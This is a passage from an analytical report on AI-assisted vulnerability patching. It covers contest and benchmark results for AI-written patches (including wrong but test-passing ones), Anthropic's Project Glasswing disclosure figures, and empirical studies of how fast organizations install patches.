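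The agents had an easier job than the contest systems because they didn't have to find the flaws or handle dozens of tasks at once. Even so, their results show that about half the repairs didn't need an elaborate system. Ordinary fuzzing without a language model also found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied these simple methods, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

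The seven finalists patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent fixed, but missed nine that at least one agent did fix. Adding those nine to the 43 patched in the contest gives 52 of 63, or 83 percent, as a rough estimate of what the tools of 2025 could patch when everything worked. Every tool failed to patch the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, which give little information about where the fault is because the program hangs instead of crashing.

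### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

For 53 of the 63 flaws, Claude Code produced patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the projects' own tests. Experts who read these patches found that they were wrong for 20 of the 53 flaws, or 38 percent. For MultiRetrieval, the figure was 26 of 57, or 46 percent.

Some of these patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place. Others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library gave pixels along the edges the wrong colors. Another, in a program that unpacks archives, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it should only have checked them. A third created a memory leak by deleting the line that freed the memory. A user might not notice the wrong colors, but an equally subtle change in a valve controller could alter how far the valve opens.

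The best contest systems did better. About 16 percent of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and 21 percent of Trail of Bits' were wrong, while all 11 of Shellphish's were right. These figures aren't quite comparable with the laboratory ones, because the contest systems discarded some bad patches before submitting. Extra checks still seem to help, though Shellphish's small total suggests that strict checks may leave fewer patches to submit.

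Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws, using versions from February 2026. The best combinations correctly patched about 45, or 71 percent, compared with Claude Code's 33 in the earlier test. About 20 percent of the best combinations' passing patches were still wrong, as were about 40 percent of the weakest combination's. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

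The reviewers found that 145 of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Most commonly, in 55 cases, the patch changed the program's normal behavior. In 38 cases it treated the symptom, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak. The team also tried having an AI agent choose among patches from different agents. Three candidates were usually enough for the chosen patches to match or beat those of the best single agent.

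Flaws are harder to repair when the cause lies far from the crash. *Prism* (2026) describes a system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the competition, or 84 percent. It fixed only 13 of the 21 flaws, or 62 percent, where the code that needed changing did not appear in the crash report.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built a larger test from such cases. They moved old flaws from 32 C and C++ projects into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines, because AI agents may remember the original fix. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the ones human developers had written years before.

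The test has 213 tasks and checks each patch in three ways. Shen and colleagues first generate variants of the crashing input and check whether any still crashes the patched program. They then run harmless inputs through the patched program and compare its output with that of a version they repaired by hand. Finally, they run the project's tests.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Passes every check |
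|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 57% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92% | 48% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72% | 43% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 47% | 30% |

Buttercup and RoboDuck ran on the same model as Codex but did worse. Both often gave up without producing a patch. Shen and colleagues think Atlantis fell short partly because it was designed for weaker models. For example, one of its patching agents is allowed to change only one function.

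Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted its score only from 59 to 61.5 percent, and none of the 11 agents in the study solved 67 of the 213 tasks. Shen and colleagues chose flaws that are hard to trace, so the 59 percent is not a general success rate. It may also be slightly too high, because they read the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7 percent left part of the cause unrepaired.

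One flaw from the older benchmark shows how this happens. The compiler in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, should pack a function call's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the program crashed when it looked for the list. The developers corrected the number, while an AI agent added a check where the crash occurred. The agent's check stopped the reported crash, but similar calls elsewhere still failed, and some inputs passed the check and gave wrong results without warning.

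*DeepDiff* (2026) points out that outside a benchmark there is no correct patch to compare a new one with. A project's own tests may also never run the lines that the patch changed. Owners can compare the program's output before and after patching, but they must then decide which differences are intended.

Human review catches many of these errors and can be quick. Zhang and colleagues spent one person-week checking the patches from each simple agent, which averages less than 40 minutes for each of the 63 flaws. But the reviewers had the source code and knew what the program was supposed to do, and for a legacy system there may be nobody left who knows that.

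Faulty patches can also delay deployment. Suppose a plant installs patches at one shutdown a year, and one patch in five proves faulty after installation. The plant removes it and waits a year for a replacement, which has the same chance of being faulty. On average, this adds three months to the wait for a working patch (0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 years), far more time than the plant saves by having the patch written in 45 minutes. Good testing before the shutdown would avoid most of that delay, so AI-written patches make testing more important for such plants.

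### What the contest left out

The systems started with the full source code and working build instructions, which a trailing state may lack for foreign equipment. The programs also ran on ordinary cloud servers, so no patch had to fit into a controller's small memory, meet a millisecond deadline or work with a particular sensor.

The 45 minutes ended when a system submitted its patch. Nobody had to certify it, schedule an outage or install it on a machine in use. At the award ceremony, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said that patching a vulnerability in health care takes 491 days on average. CyberScoop reports the figure without giving its source, so it may be unreliable. If it is roughly right, the stage the contest measured is a tiny part of the total time.

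Five projects went unscored because they had no harnesses. They included the core of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small controllers, and lwIP, which handles network traffic on similar devices. The contest did score Mongoose, a networking library that device makers also use, but it produced no scores for the kind of operating system that might run the valve controller. AI could also write harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues suggest including that task in future contests.

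### The tools after the contest

All seven finalists released their systems as open source, so a trailing state can download them, but it would still need a language model to run them. In the final, about 94 percent of the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one team used an open-source model that it had trained further. A state without access to these American companies' models would have to substitute its own, and the tests from 2026 suggest that the choice of model matters more than the system around it.

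The released code was also hard to reuse. Andrew Chin, who leads a Georgia Institute of Technology project to make the systems easier to run, said that they needed incompatible computing setups and that nobody was maintaining them for the long term (Georgia Tech, 2026). His project has adapted Atlantis to run on a laptop and work alongside other systems.

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to get the tools used on software important to critical infrastructure. Each team could earn up to $200,000, in increments of $10,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). When the offer ended in March 2026, teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Much of this software runs inside industrial and medical equipment, so the fixes may eventually reach those devices. The count doesn't measure how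 many machines have installed the fixes.

Infrastructure operators have been slow to sign up. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the tools would work in their networks, and others thought their own staff were enough. Some wanted the help but could not get permission, which he called the biggest limitation so far. Theori sells its system, so he has an interest in faster adoption. But the operators he describes hesitated even to let AI look for flaws, before there was any patch to install.

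Trail of Bits extended its work to medical devices through a partnership with the US health department. It had to build an entirely new system because the software in these devices usually comes as machine code without source code, which is harder for AI to analyze. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of hospitals and their suppliers, but he did not say how many devices now run the repaired software.

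## What happened when AI searched real software at scale

The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted most of the flaws and judged the patches themselves. Outside a contest, someone who finds a flaw has to convince the maintainer (the person or team responsible for the code) that it is real, and the maintainer has to find time to fix it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers unusually detailed public counts of how many flaws get through those stages. The project began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave makers of widely used software access to its Mythos Preview model to search their own code. Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without telling anyone (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

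### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

By May 22, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity grades. Reviewers, most of them from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those, reproducing each flaw before judging its severity. They confirmed that 1,587 (91 percent) were real and rated 1,094 (62 percent) high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

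Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws they knew about, or 14 percent. Dividing 75 by 23,019 gives a misleading repair rate of 0.3 percent, because maintainers had not yet heard of most of the 23,019. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic had sent 175 of the 530 without an outside check, and only the model had estimated their severity. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

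Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and maintainers had fixed 97, or 6 percent, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 1,066 lesser ones, of which maintainers had fixed 22, or 2 percent. They had fixed serious flaws at about seven times that rate, so the low overall percentage partly reflects sensible priorities.

The newest totals on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard cover all severities and 680 projects, so they are comparable with the 97 patches, not the 75.

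| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers received more than the 5,087 reports in the November count, which excludes many reports that Anthropic found to be duplicates of one another and some that it had withdrawn.

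### Where the flaws wait

Most of the candidates are waiting for someone to check them. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, which left roughly 28,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly a queue formed in early 2026. An earlier Claude model reported a flaw in the Firefox browser after twenty minutes, and by the time three researchers had checked it and filed the report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

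A shortage of maintainers also delays reports before they are sent. Anthropic decides when to contact a project partly by how many reports the project's maintainers already have, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and others were real flaws that Anthropic and the firms had lacked the capacity to report.

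Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71 percent) and patched 629 (12 percent). Between May and November, reports grew by about 150 a week and known patches by about 23. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, so the pace of patching barely changed over those months. Unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Faghani's queue model predicts this kind of backlog when work arrives faster than people can finish it.

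The one figure Anthropic has given for repair time, in May, was an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. That average can only include flaws that already have patches, and 86 percent of the serious reports were still open at that point, so the eventual average is almost certainly longer.

### How much of the delay is repair

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May: the reports were recent, some patches were invisible to it, and maintainers were overloaded.

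The first reason was a good one at the time. By convention, a finder waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, so a maintainer could have patched nothing and still have been on schedule. By November, though, every report in the May total was more than five months old. If all 629 patches went to those 1,596 early reports, and 28 percent of the early reports were duplicates or were withdrawn, the share across Anthropic's public ledger of findings, more than 500 would still have no known patch. The real number is probably higher, since some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported later.

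Patches that maintainers don't announce are harder to rule out, because Anthropic has to search the code to find them. But Anthropic would need to have missed about 1,900 patches, three times as many as it knows about, for the true share of reports patched to reach half.

Maintainers themselves reported being overloaded. By May, some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped taking vulnerability reports for part of the summer to rest. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, wrote that they had also delayed a release by two weeks, to September 2, so users had to wait longer for any fixes in it. When Stenberg later changed curl's reporting rules, he described the key maintainers as strained and close to their limit. The reports curl received came from many people using many AI tools, so stopping Glasswing would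 not have stopped them.

Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for AI to find flaws and draft patches, but they help less when a project lacks people who can judge the results.

### The critics' case

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not back with details. Withholding the details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, and most of the patches came after he wrote. He still has a point, because outsiders cannot check whether the thousands of open reports describe flaws worth fixing.

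VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the project most closely. In June, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that reporting all the candidates would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Anthropic has added about 15,000 candidates since.

VulnCheck's latest critique, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is less reliable on repairs. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, based on the ledger, which names the affected project only after a flaw's disclosure period ends. The dashboard total rose by 208 over the same two months. Cornelißen compared the critique with the dashboard and concluded that Anthropic's figures do not support part of the critique. Anthropic's glossary does not explain why the ledger shows 217 fixes and the dashboard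 629, but VulnCheck also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

Anthropic uses the label "duplicate" for second copies of its own findings, so the roughly 1,650 duplicates in the ledger don't support VulnCheck's claim that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of overlap. Such overlap would help a trailing state, but 18 cases are too few to estimate how common it is.

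The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Anthropic's figure of 94 percent real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not plan to fix. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that severe. If many reports describe minor problems, maintainers may be right to leave those reports open.

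*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October. It sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that ask for them. On November 5, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The scanner had rated 44 of them low severity, according to Stenberg. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published so far, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. One project's results are weak evidence about the findings that outside firms reviewed, but they show how much work maintainers take on when nobody checks the reports first.

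### When the finders also write the patches

Sending finished patches should help maintainers who are short of time. Trail of Bits, one of the AI Cyber Challenge finalists, is trying this with OpenAI in a project called Patch the Planet. Its engineers use OpenAI's models to search a codebase, check the findings by hand and write fixes with the maintainers. In the first week, they proposed 64 changes across 19 projects and maintainers accepted 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, fixed eight reported problems themselves within hours.

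A later count, in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. The engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472, or 23 percent of all the issues, about twice Glasswing's 12 percent. The comparison is loose because the projects volunteered and some of the proposed changes are unrelated to security.

In the same count, only 207 finished patches were waiting for a maintainer, while 1,376 issues still had no patch. The contest systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, yet a team with comparable or better AI had patches for only a third of the issues it had found. Trail of Bits says the costly work now includes confirming a flaw, judging its severity and writing a patch that the maintainer will accept.

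### Organizations that repair their own code

Mozilla, by contrast, used a single release of its browser, Firefox 150, to fix 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* classes 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, including those for flaws found in other ways, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

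Mozilla could do this because it already had most of what it needed, including a fuzzing system on which it built its AI search. The AI had to produce a test that reproduced each flaw, which screened out speculative reports before engineers saw them. Other parts of the system removed duplicates and tracked each repair. More than 100 people contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. They worked long days for months, and the pace may not be sustainable.

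Earlier design work also made some repairs unnecessary. Mozilla had once received several reports of attacks that altered basic objects in the browser's most privileged process. Its engineers locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case. When they read the AI's logs, they saw that it had tried this kind of attack many times and failed.

Companies that use Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a customer's own code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They fixed about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the rate in the open-source projects. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers. The figure is hard to interpret further without knowing how many companies took part, how serious the flaws were or how many they left unfixed. Glasswing's partners had found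 more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by May, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

If a browser company owned the message-decoding library in the invented example, an engineer paid to maintain it would receive a test that triggers the flaw, add the two-line length check, run thousands of existing tests overnight and put the change in the next release. A volunteer who owned the library would make the same fix, but would have to fit the work around a job and perhaps 44 other reports, and might have to write the tests. Even when the fix was ready, the volunteer could not make the companies that use the library release new versions of their products.

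Mozilla's example is encouraging for a trailing state with money and engineers. Mozilla raised its output of security fixes by at least 14 times, with roughly four fixes for each person who contributed code. At that ratio, repairing 10,000 flaws would take 2,500 engineers a month, or about 420 engineers six months. This estimate is rough because some of the work began before April and many contributors may have spent only part of their time on it. A large state could find that many programmers, but few would know the code of a 20-year-old valve controller, which may also lack the tests that let Mozilla move quickly.

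### More patches to install

When vendors fix flaws faster, everyone who runs their products has more patches to install. According to Anthropic, by May a release from the network security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft said it expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model had large effects, but Mozilla's monthly record shows the same pattern. Across all software, VulnCheck counted 93,450 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by early November.

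Garrity told the Open Source Security (2026) podcast that the number of flaws attackers are known to exploit has not risen with the number found, and that VulnCheck had found attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. For an ordinary company, this is a reason to install the few urgent patches first and take more time over the rest. It is less reassuring for a government facing a rival state, because peacetime counts would miss any exploits saved for a war.

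On May 1, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave". Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that skilled people using AI could now exploit long-neglected weaknesses at scale, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, he said he expected a "forced correction" across open-source, commercial and online software, with a rush of updates to install.

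The NCSC advises updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Those exceptions are understandable, but they cover many of the machines that a trailing state would most need to protect. Whitehouse, quoted by Check Point, also warned that some legacy technology cannot receive updates at all. A patch wave leaves such equipment unprotected and at greater risk from patch diffing.

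A plant that can install patches may run out of time to test them. If its engineers need a day to test each patch and have 20 working days before the annual shutdown, they can test 20. If the vendor releases 100, they must either test them in groups, which makes a fault harder to trace, or leave 80 for the following year. Aspen Digital (2026), a policy program, lists the capacity to absorb patches among the new limits on security, along with the capacity to check reports and maintainers' time.

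None of the Glasswing or Mozilla figures measure how many users installed the fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and cautions that the fix may not be widely installed. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a release to protect people who update late. Even interested users can be slow to update. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, wrote that the post was a reminder to update Firefox on a phone, where the waiting update was dated two weeks earlier.

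Getting a patch onto equipment takes more steps. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, which let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website or server is genuine. The library's maintainers have patched it, but each device maker that uses wolfSSL must now release its own update before owners can install the fix. The dashboard counts the flaw as patched regardless of how many devices have the fix.

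## Measured patching speed in ordinary networks

Two studies of Google's Chrome browser differ widely on how fast people install its updates. One found that 97 percent of copies had a new version within 21 days of its release. The other, *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), found that patches took 246 days to reach 90 percent. The first counted browsers that contacted Google's servers, so it missed copies that nobody was using. The second examined the files on people's computers and counted every vulnerable copy, including unused ones.

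Forgotten copies of a program matter because an attacker can sometimes make a computer open one. Half the computers in the study had Flash, a program for playing video and animation, both in the browser and inside another product, Adobe Air. If the owner had updated only the browser's copy, an attacker could send a video file that opened in the Adobe Air copy.

### Which machines get counted

Researchers measure patching in four main ways, and each leaves out some machines.

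In an internet scan, a program contacts millions of machines and reads their software's version number, or sends a harmless test message to check for the flaw. The scan covers only machines that respond to connections from the internet, so it would miss a valve controller behind a firewall. Version numbers can also be misleading, because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the number.

Nappa and colleagues used telemetry, the data that software sends back to its maker, from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners ran Symantec's security products and had agreed to share data. Telemetry covers programs that internet scans can't reach, but people who install security software may be more careful than average, which could make patching look faster than it is. Logs from an update service can make it look faster still. One study of Windows Update found that 80 percent of users received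 a patch within 24 hours, but it left out computers where someone had turned off automatic updates, as company administrators often do.

Many organizations pay a security firm to scan their machines from inside the network. The records are detailed, but they cover only paying customers and the machines those customers choose to scan. A flaw can also disappear from the records because someone unplugged the machine. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins, finds that attackers favor routers and similar devices at the edge of company networks. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that companies often install these devices and then forget about them.

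Surveys reach organizations that share no technical data, but they rely on self-reporting. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey which found that 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some of those businesses probably miss that deadline, and some businesses without a written policy may still patch quickly.

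These data sets cover offices, homes and internet servers, where patching should be easiest. They would not normally include systems such as a warship's radar console.

### Half-lives and long tails

The half-life of a vulnerability is the time it takes owners to fix half of the affected machines. Kandek (2009), in *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0*, calculated a half-life of 29.5 days for critical flaws, using 104 million scans that customers of the security company Qualys ran in 2008. The half-life was 21 days at service companies and 51 days at manufacturers. These figures come mostly from workstations and servers, so they are weak evidence of how quickly manufacturers patch equipment on the factory floor.

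At that pace, less than 1 percent of machines would still be vulnerable after seven months. Kandek expected this result, but the vulnerable share fell quickly at first and then settled at between 5 and 10 percent. Some machines in this long tail run old applications that stop working if anyone updates the software beneath them, while others are machines the staff have forgotten. New machines also join the tail when someone sets them up from an old copy of the software that still contains the flaw. In 2009, sensors were still detecting more than 70,000 machines infected with Slammer, a 2003 worm that used a flaw Microsoft had patched in 2002.

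Nappa and colleagues found that patching was slower on the computers they studied, and that the last computers took longer to patch. They followed 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, disclosed between 2008 and 2012. The vendors were prompt, and for 77 percent of the flaws, patching began within a week before or after disclosure. Patches then took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Only 37 percent of updates reached 90 percent of computers before the records ended, and 26 percent reached 95 percent. Even Chrome, the fastest of the ten, took 201 days to get from 90 to 95 percent.

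Automatic updates cut the half-life from 41 days to 27. Knowing the danger also helped, but computers that appeared from their tools to belong to security analysts still had a half-life of 18 days.

For 54 of the flaws, Nappa and colleagues could also date the first record of an exploit. For the median flaw, at most 14 percent of vulnerable computers had the patch by that date. The true share was probably lower, because attackers often have an exploit before anyone records it. Antivirus software or other defenses may still have stopped some exploits on unpatched computers.

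Lohn and Jackson use a half-life of 100 days in their exponential curve, while the older studies that Nappa and colleagues review report half-lives from about 6 days to no decline at all. Measured patching speed therefore differs widely between programs and between ways of counting, and a single number for ordinary networks would not show this.

The six-day figure comes from an emergency, so it is more relevant to a threatened state than the averages are. When a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was announced in 2002, server owners patched in two bursts, one after the announcement and one after the release of a worm that used the flaw. Each burst was mostly over in two weeks, and almost nobody patched after a month. Owners of web servers vulnerable to the Code Red worm patched slowly at first, then rushed to patch when the worm started spreading again. Fear speeds up patching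 on ordinary servers, so part of the usual delay comes from owners giving patching a low priority. But many machines were still vulnerable after both rushes.

### The 2026 breach report

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. For the 2026 edition, Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records from four yearly reporting cycles. They concern flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which are the flaws that owners have most reason to fix. (US civilian agencies have deadlines for fixing them, but private companies do not.)

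*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of cases in Qualys's 2025 data, each being one flaw on one machine, were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. The share still open leveled off at 9 percent, or roughly 47 million cases, whereas a constant proportional rate of patching would have left about 2 percent open by day 100. In Kandek's 2008 data from the same company, 5 to 10 percent of cases stayed open. The two datasets are not strictly comparable because the customers and flaws have changed, but the share left open has not obviously fallen despite 17 years of better tools.

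Abbasi attributes the worse result in 2025 to volume. The median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days, while the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over the four cycles. Owners fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30 percent more than the year before, but this was a smaller share of the total. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells.

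The same totals also support a more hopeful reading. At the start of the series, 31 million of the 68.7 million cases, or 45 percent, were open on day 28. By 2025, owners faced nearly eight times as many cases and left a smaller share open, although the 184 million open cases still gave attackers many to choose from.

The Verizon report also found that organizations patched only 26 percent of the listed flaws, down from 38 percent, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to CPO Magazine. These figures look worse than the 65 percent of cases closed within 28 days, probably because they count a flaw as patched only when an organization has fixed it everywhere. A company that patches a flaw on 95 of its 100 machines in a week has closed 95 percent of its cases, but the flaw would still count as unpatched. The remaining five machines may matter more to an intruder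 who needs only one way in.

### A median of 1,668 days

*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter, 2026) reports a far longer delay, with a median "time to patch" for critical flaws of 1,668 days, more than four and a half years. If patching really took that long, the value of AI that writes patches in minutes would depend on who caused the delay. Such AI would look extremely useful if vendors were slow to write patches, but useless if owners were slow to install them.

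The figure measures neither, because Sinterhauf and colleagues had no patch dates for the 31,430 critical flaws in their data. Instead, they used the date someone last edited each flaw's record in a public database. Editors change records for many reasons, such as adding a link or revising a severity score. Sinterhauf and colleagues note that maintainers patched Heartbleed, a famous OpenSSL flaw, within two days in 2014. If an editor had corrected Heartbleed's record in 2024, this method would have given it a ten-year patch delay.

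The method also makes recent years look better whether or not patching got faster, because the data end in May 2025. A flaw published in January 2024, for example, could not show a delay of more than about 17 months. The 1,668-day figure measures how long people keep editing database records, so it should not be used to estimate patch latency.

### How an average can be negative

Mandiant measures time-to-exploit as the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack, so the figure is negative when the attack comes first. The average was −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security.

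Suppose attackers first use four flaws 3, 5, 10 and 14 days after their patches are released, and a fifth flaw 67 days before its patch. The average time from patch to first use is −7 days ((3 + 5 + 10 + 14 − 67) / 5), but the median is 5 days. Owners had time to patch four of the five flaws before attackers used them.

Mandiant's data for 2023 were skewed the other way. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google Cloud's security forum, reports that attackers used 97 of 138 exploited flaws before a patch existed. The published average time to exploit was still positive, at five days, but it would have been 47 days if Mandiant had not left out 15 unusually slow cases, as prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* explains. Because 15 cases can move the average by six weeks, it is a poor guide to any one flaw. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report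 Infographic* shows a similar gap in the time before CISA lists a serious flaw as exploited, with a mean of 28.5 days and a median of 5 in 2025.

All these figures cover only flaws known to have been attacked, a minority of all flaws. Rapid7, a security company, confirmed the exploitation of 146, or 0.8 percent, of the serious flaws disclosed in 2025. So the −7 days cannot mean that attackers typically reach a newly found flaw before the vendor does. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so the −7 days does not reflect a surge in zero-days either.

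Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, but that share may grow. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin compares the roughly 240 flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025 with about 4,000 rated critical that year. Chauvin thinks attackers left most of the others alone because they lacked time to write exploits, which AI now does quickly.

Dates of first attack are also uncertain, so averages in whole days look more precise than they are. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to reconstruct these dates from public records at Luxembourg's national incident response center. Most of the dates they found were the day a catalog listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. In their first attempt, 40 percent of the supposed attack dates were wrong because one source had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack.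 After they removed doubtful cases, 59 flaws remained whose patch followed evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. This is close to Mandiant's figure only by coincidence, because the sample of 59 excludes every flaw whose patch came first, and in most cases the 7.6 days run from a catalog listing to a fix by a company that redistributes the software.

A patch is still useful when attacks begin before its release. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and at least three more started using it after Microsoft had released patches in late July, Help Net Security reported. Patching the same day would have protected an owner from the later groups. When attackers wait for a patch, they usually strike within a month of its release, according to CPO Magazine, but about a third of the cases in the Qualys data are still open after a month.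 Flaws stay useful to attackers for longer than that. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, found that attackers have the most success in the two years after disclosure, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024).

For the trailing state, the long tail determines how many machines its rival can still reach once a patch exists.

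### WannaCry and Log4Shell

Microsoft patched a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing protocol on March 14, 2017. Fifty-nine days later, on May 12, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment. Sinterhauf and colleagues put the damage at more than $4 billion. Owners of supported Windows computers could have stopped the worm by installing the March update.

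WannaCry's exploit, EternalBlue, was reportedly developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked in April. The exposure window had therefore opened before Microsoft wrote the patch, much as it would for a trailing state whose rival kept an exploit in reserve. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a public patch for it only after the attack had begun, so owners of those machines could not have installed one in time. They could have turned off the old protocol that EternalBlue exploited, if nothing important depended on it.

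Six months after disclosure, 20 percent of organizations were still vulnerable, according to Sinterhauf and colleagues. The tail in the Qualys data suggests that even at the 2025 pace of patching, at least 9 percent of cases would still have been open on the day WannaCry struck. A worm can still spread widely under those conditions, because each machine it infects scans for others.

Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. An attacker could type a specially written line into a login box. When the program logged that line, the library fetched the attacker's code and ran it. The maintainers released a patch within days, found that it was incomplete, and released more that month.

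Most organizations had never knowingly installed Log4j. It came inside other products, sometimes several layers deep, so they had to work out which of their systems contained it, then wait for each product's vendor to release a new version. Nappa and colleagues measured a simple form of this problem, in which two programs shared the same flawed code. The second program's patch came a median of 11 days after the first, with a maximum of 118 days.

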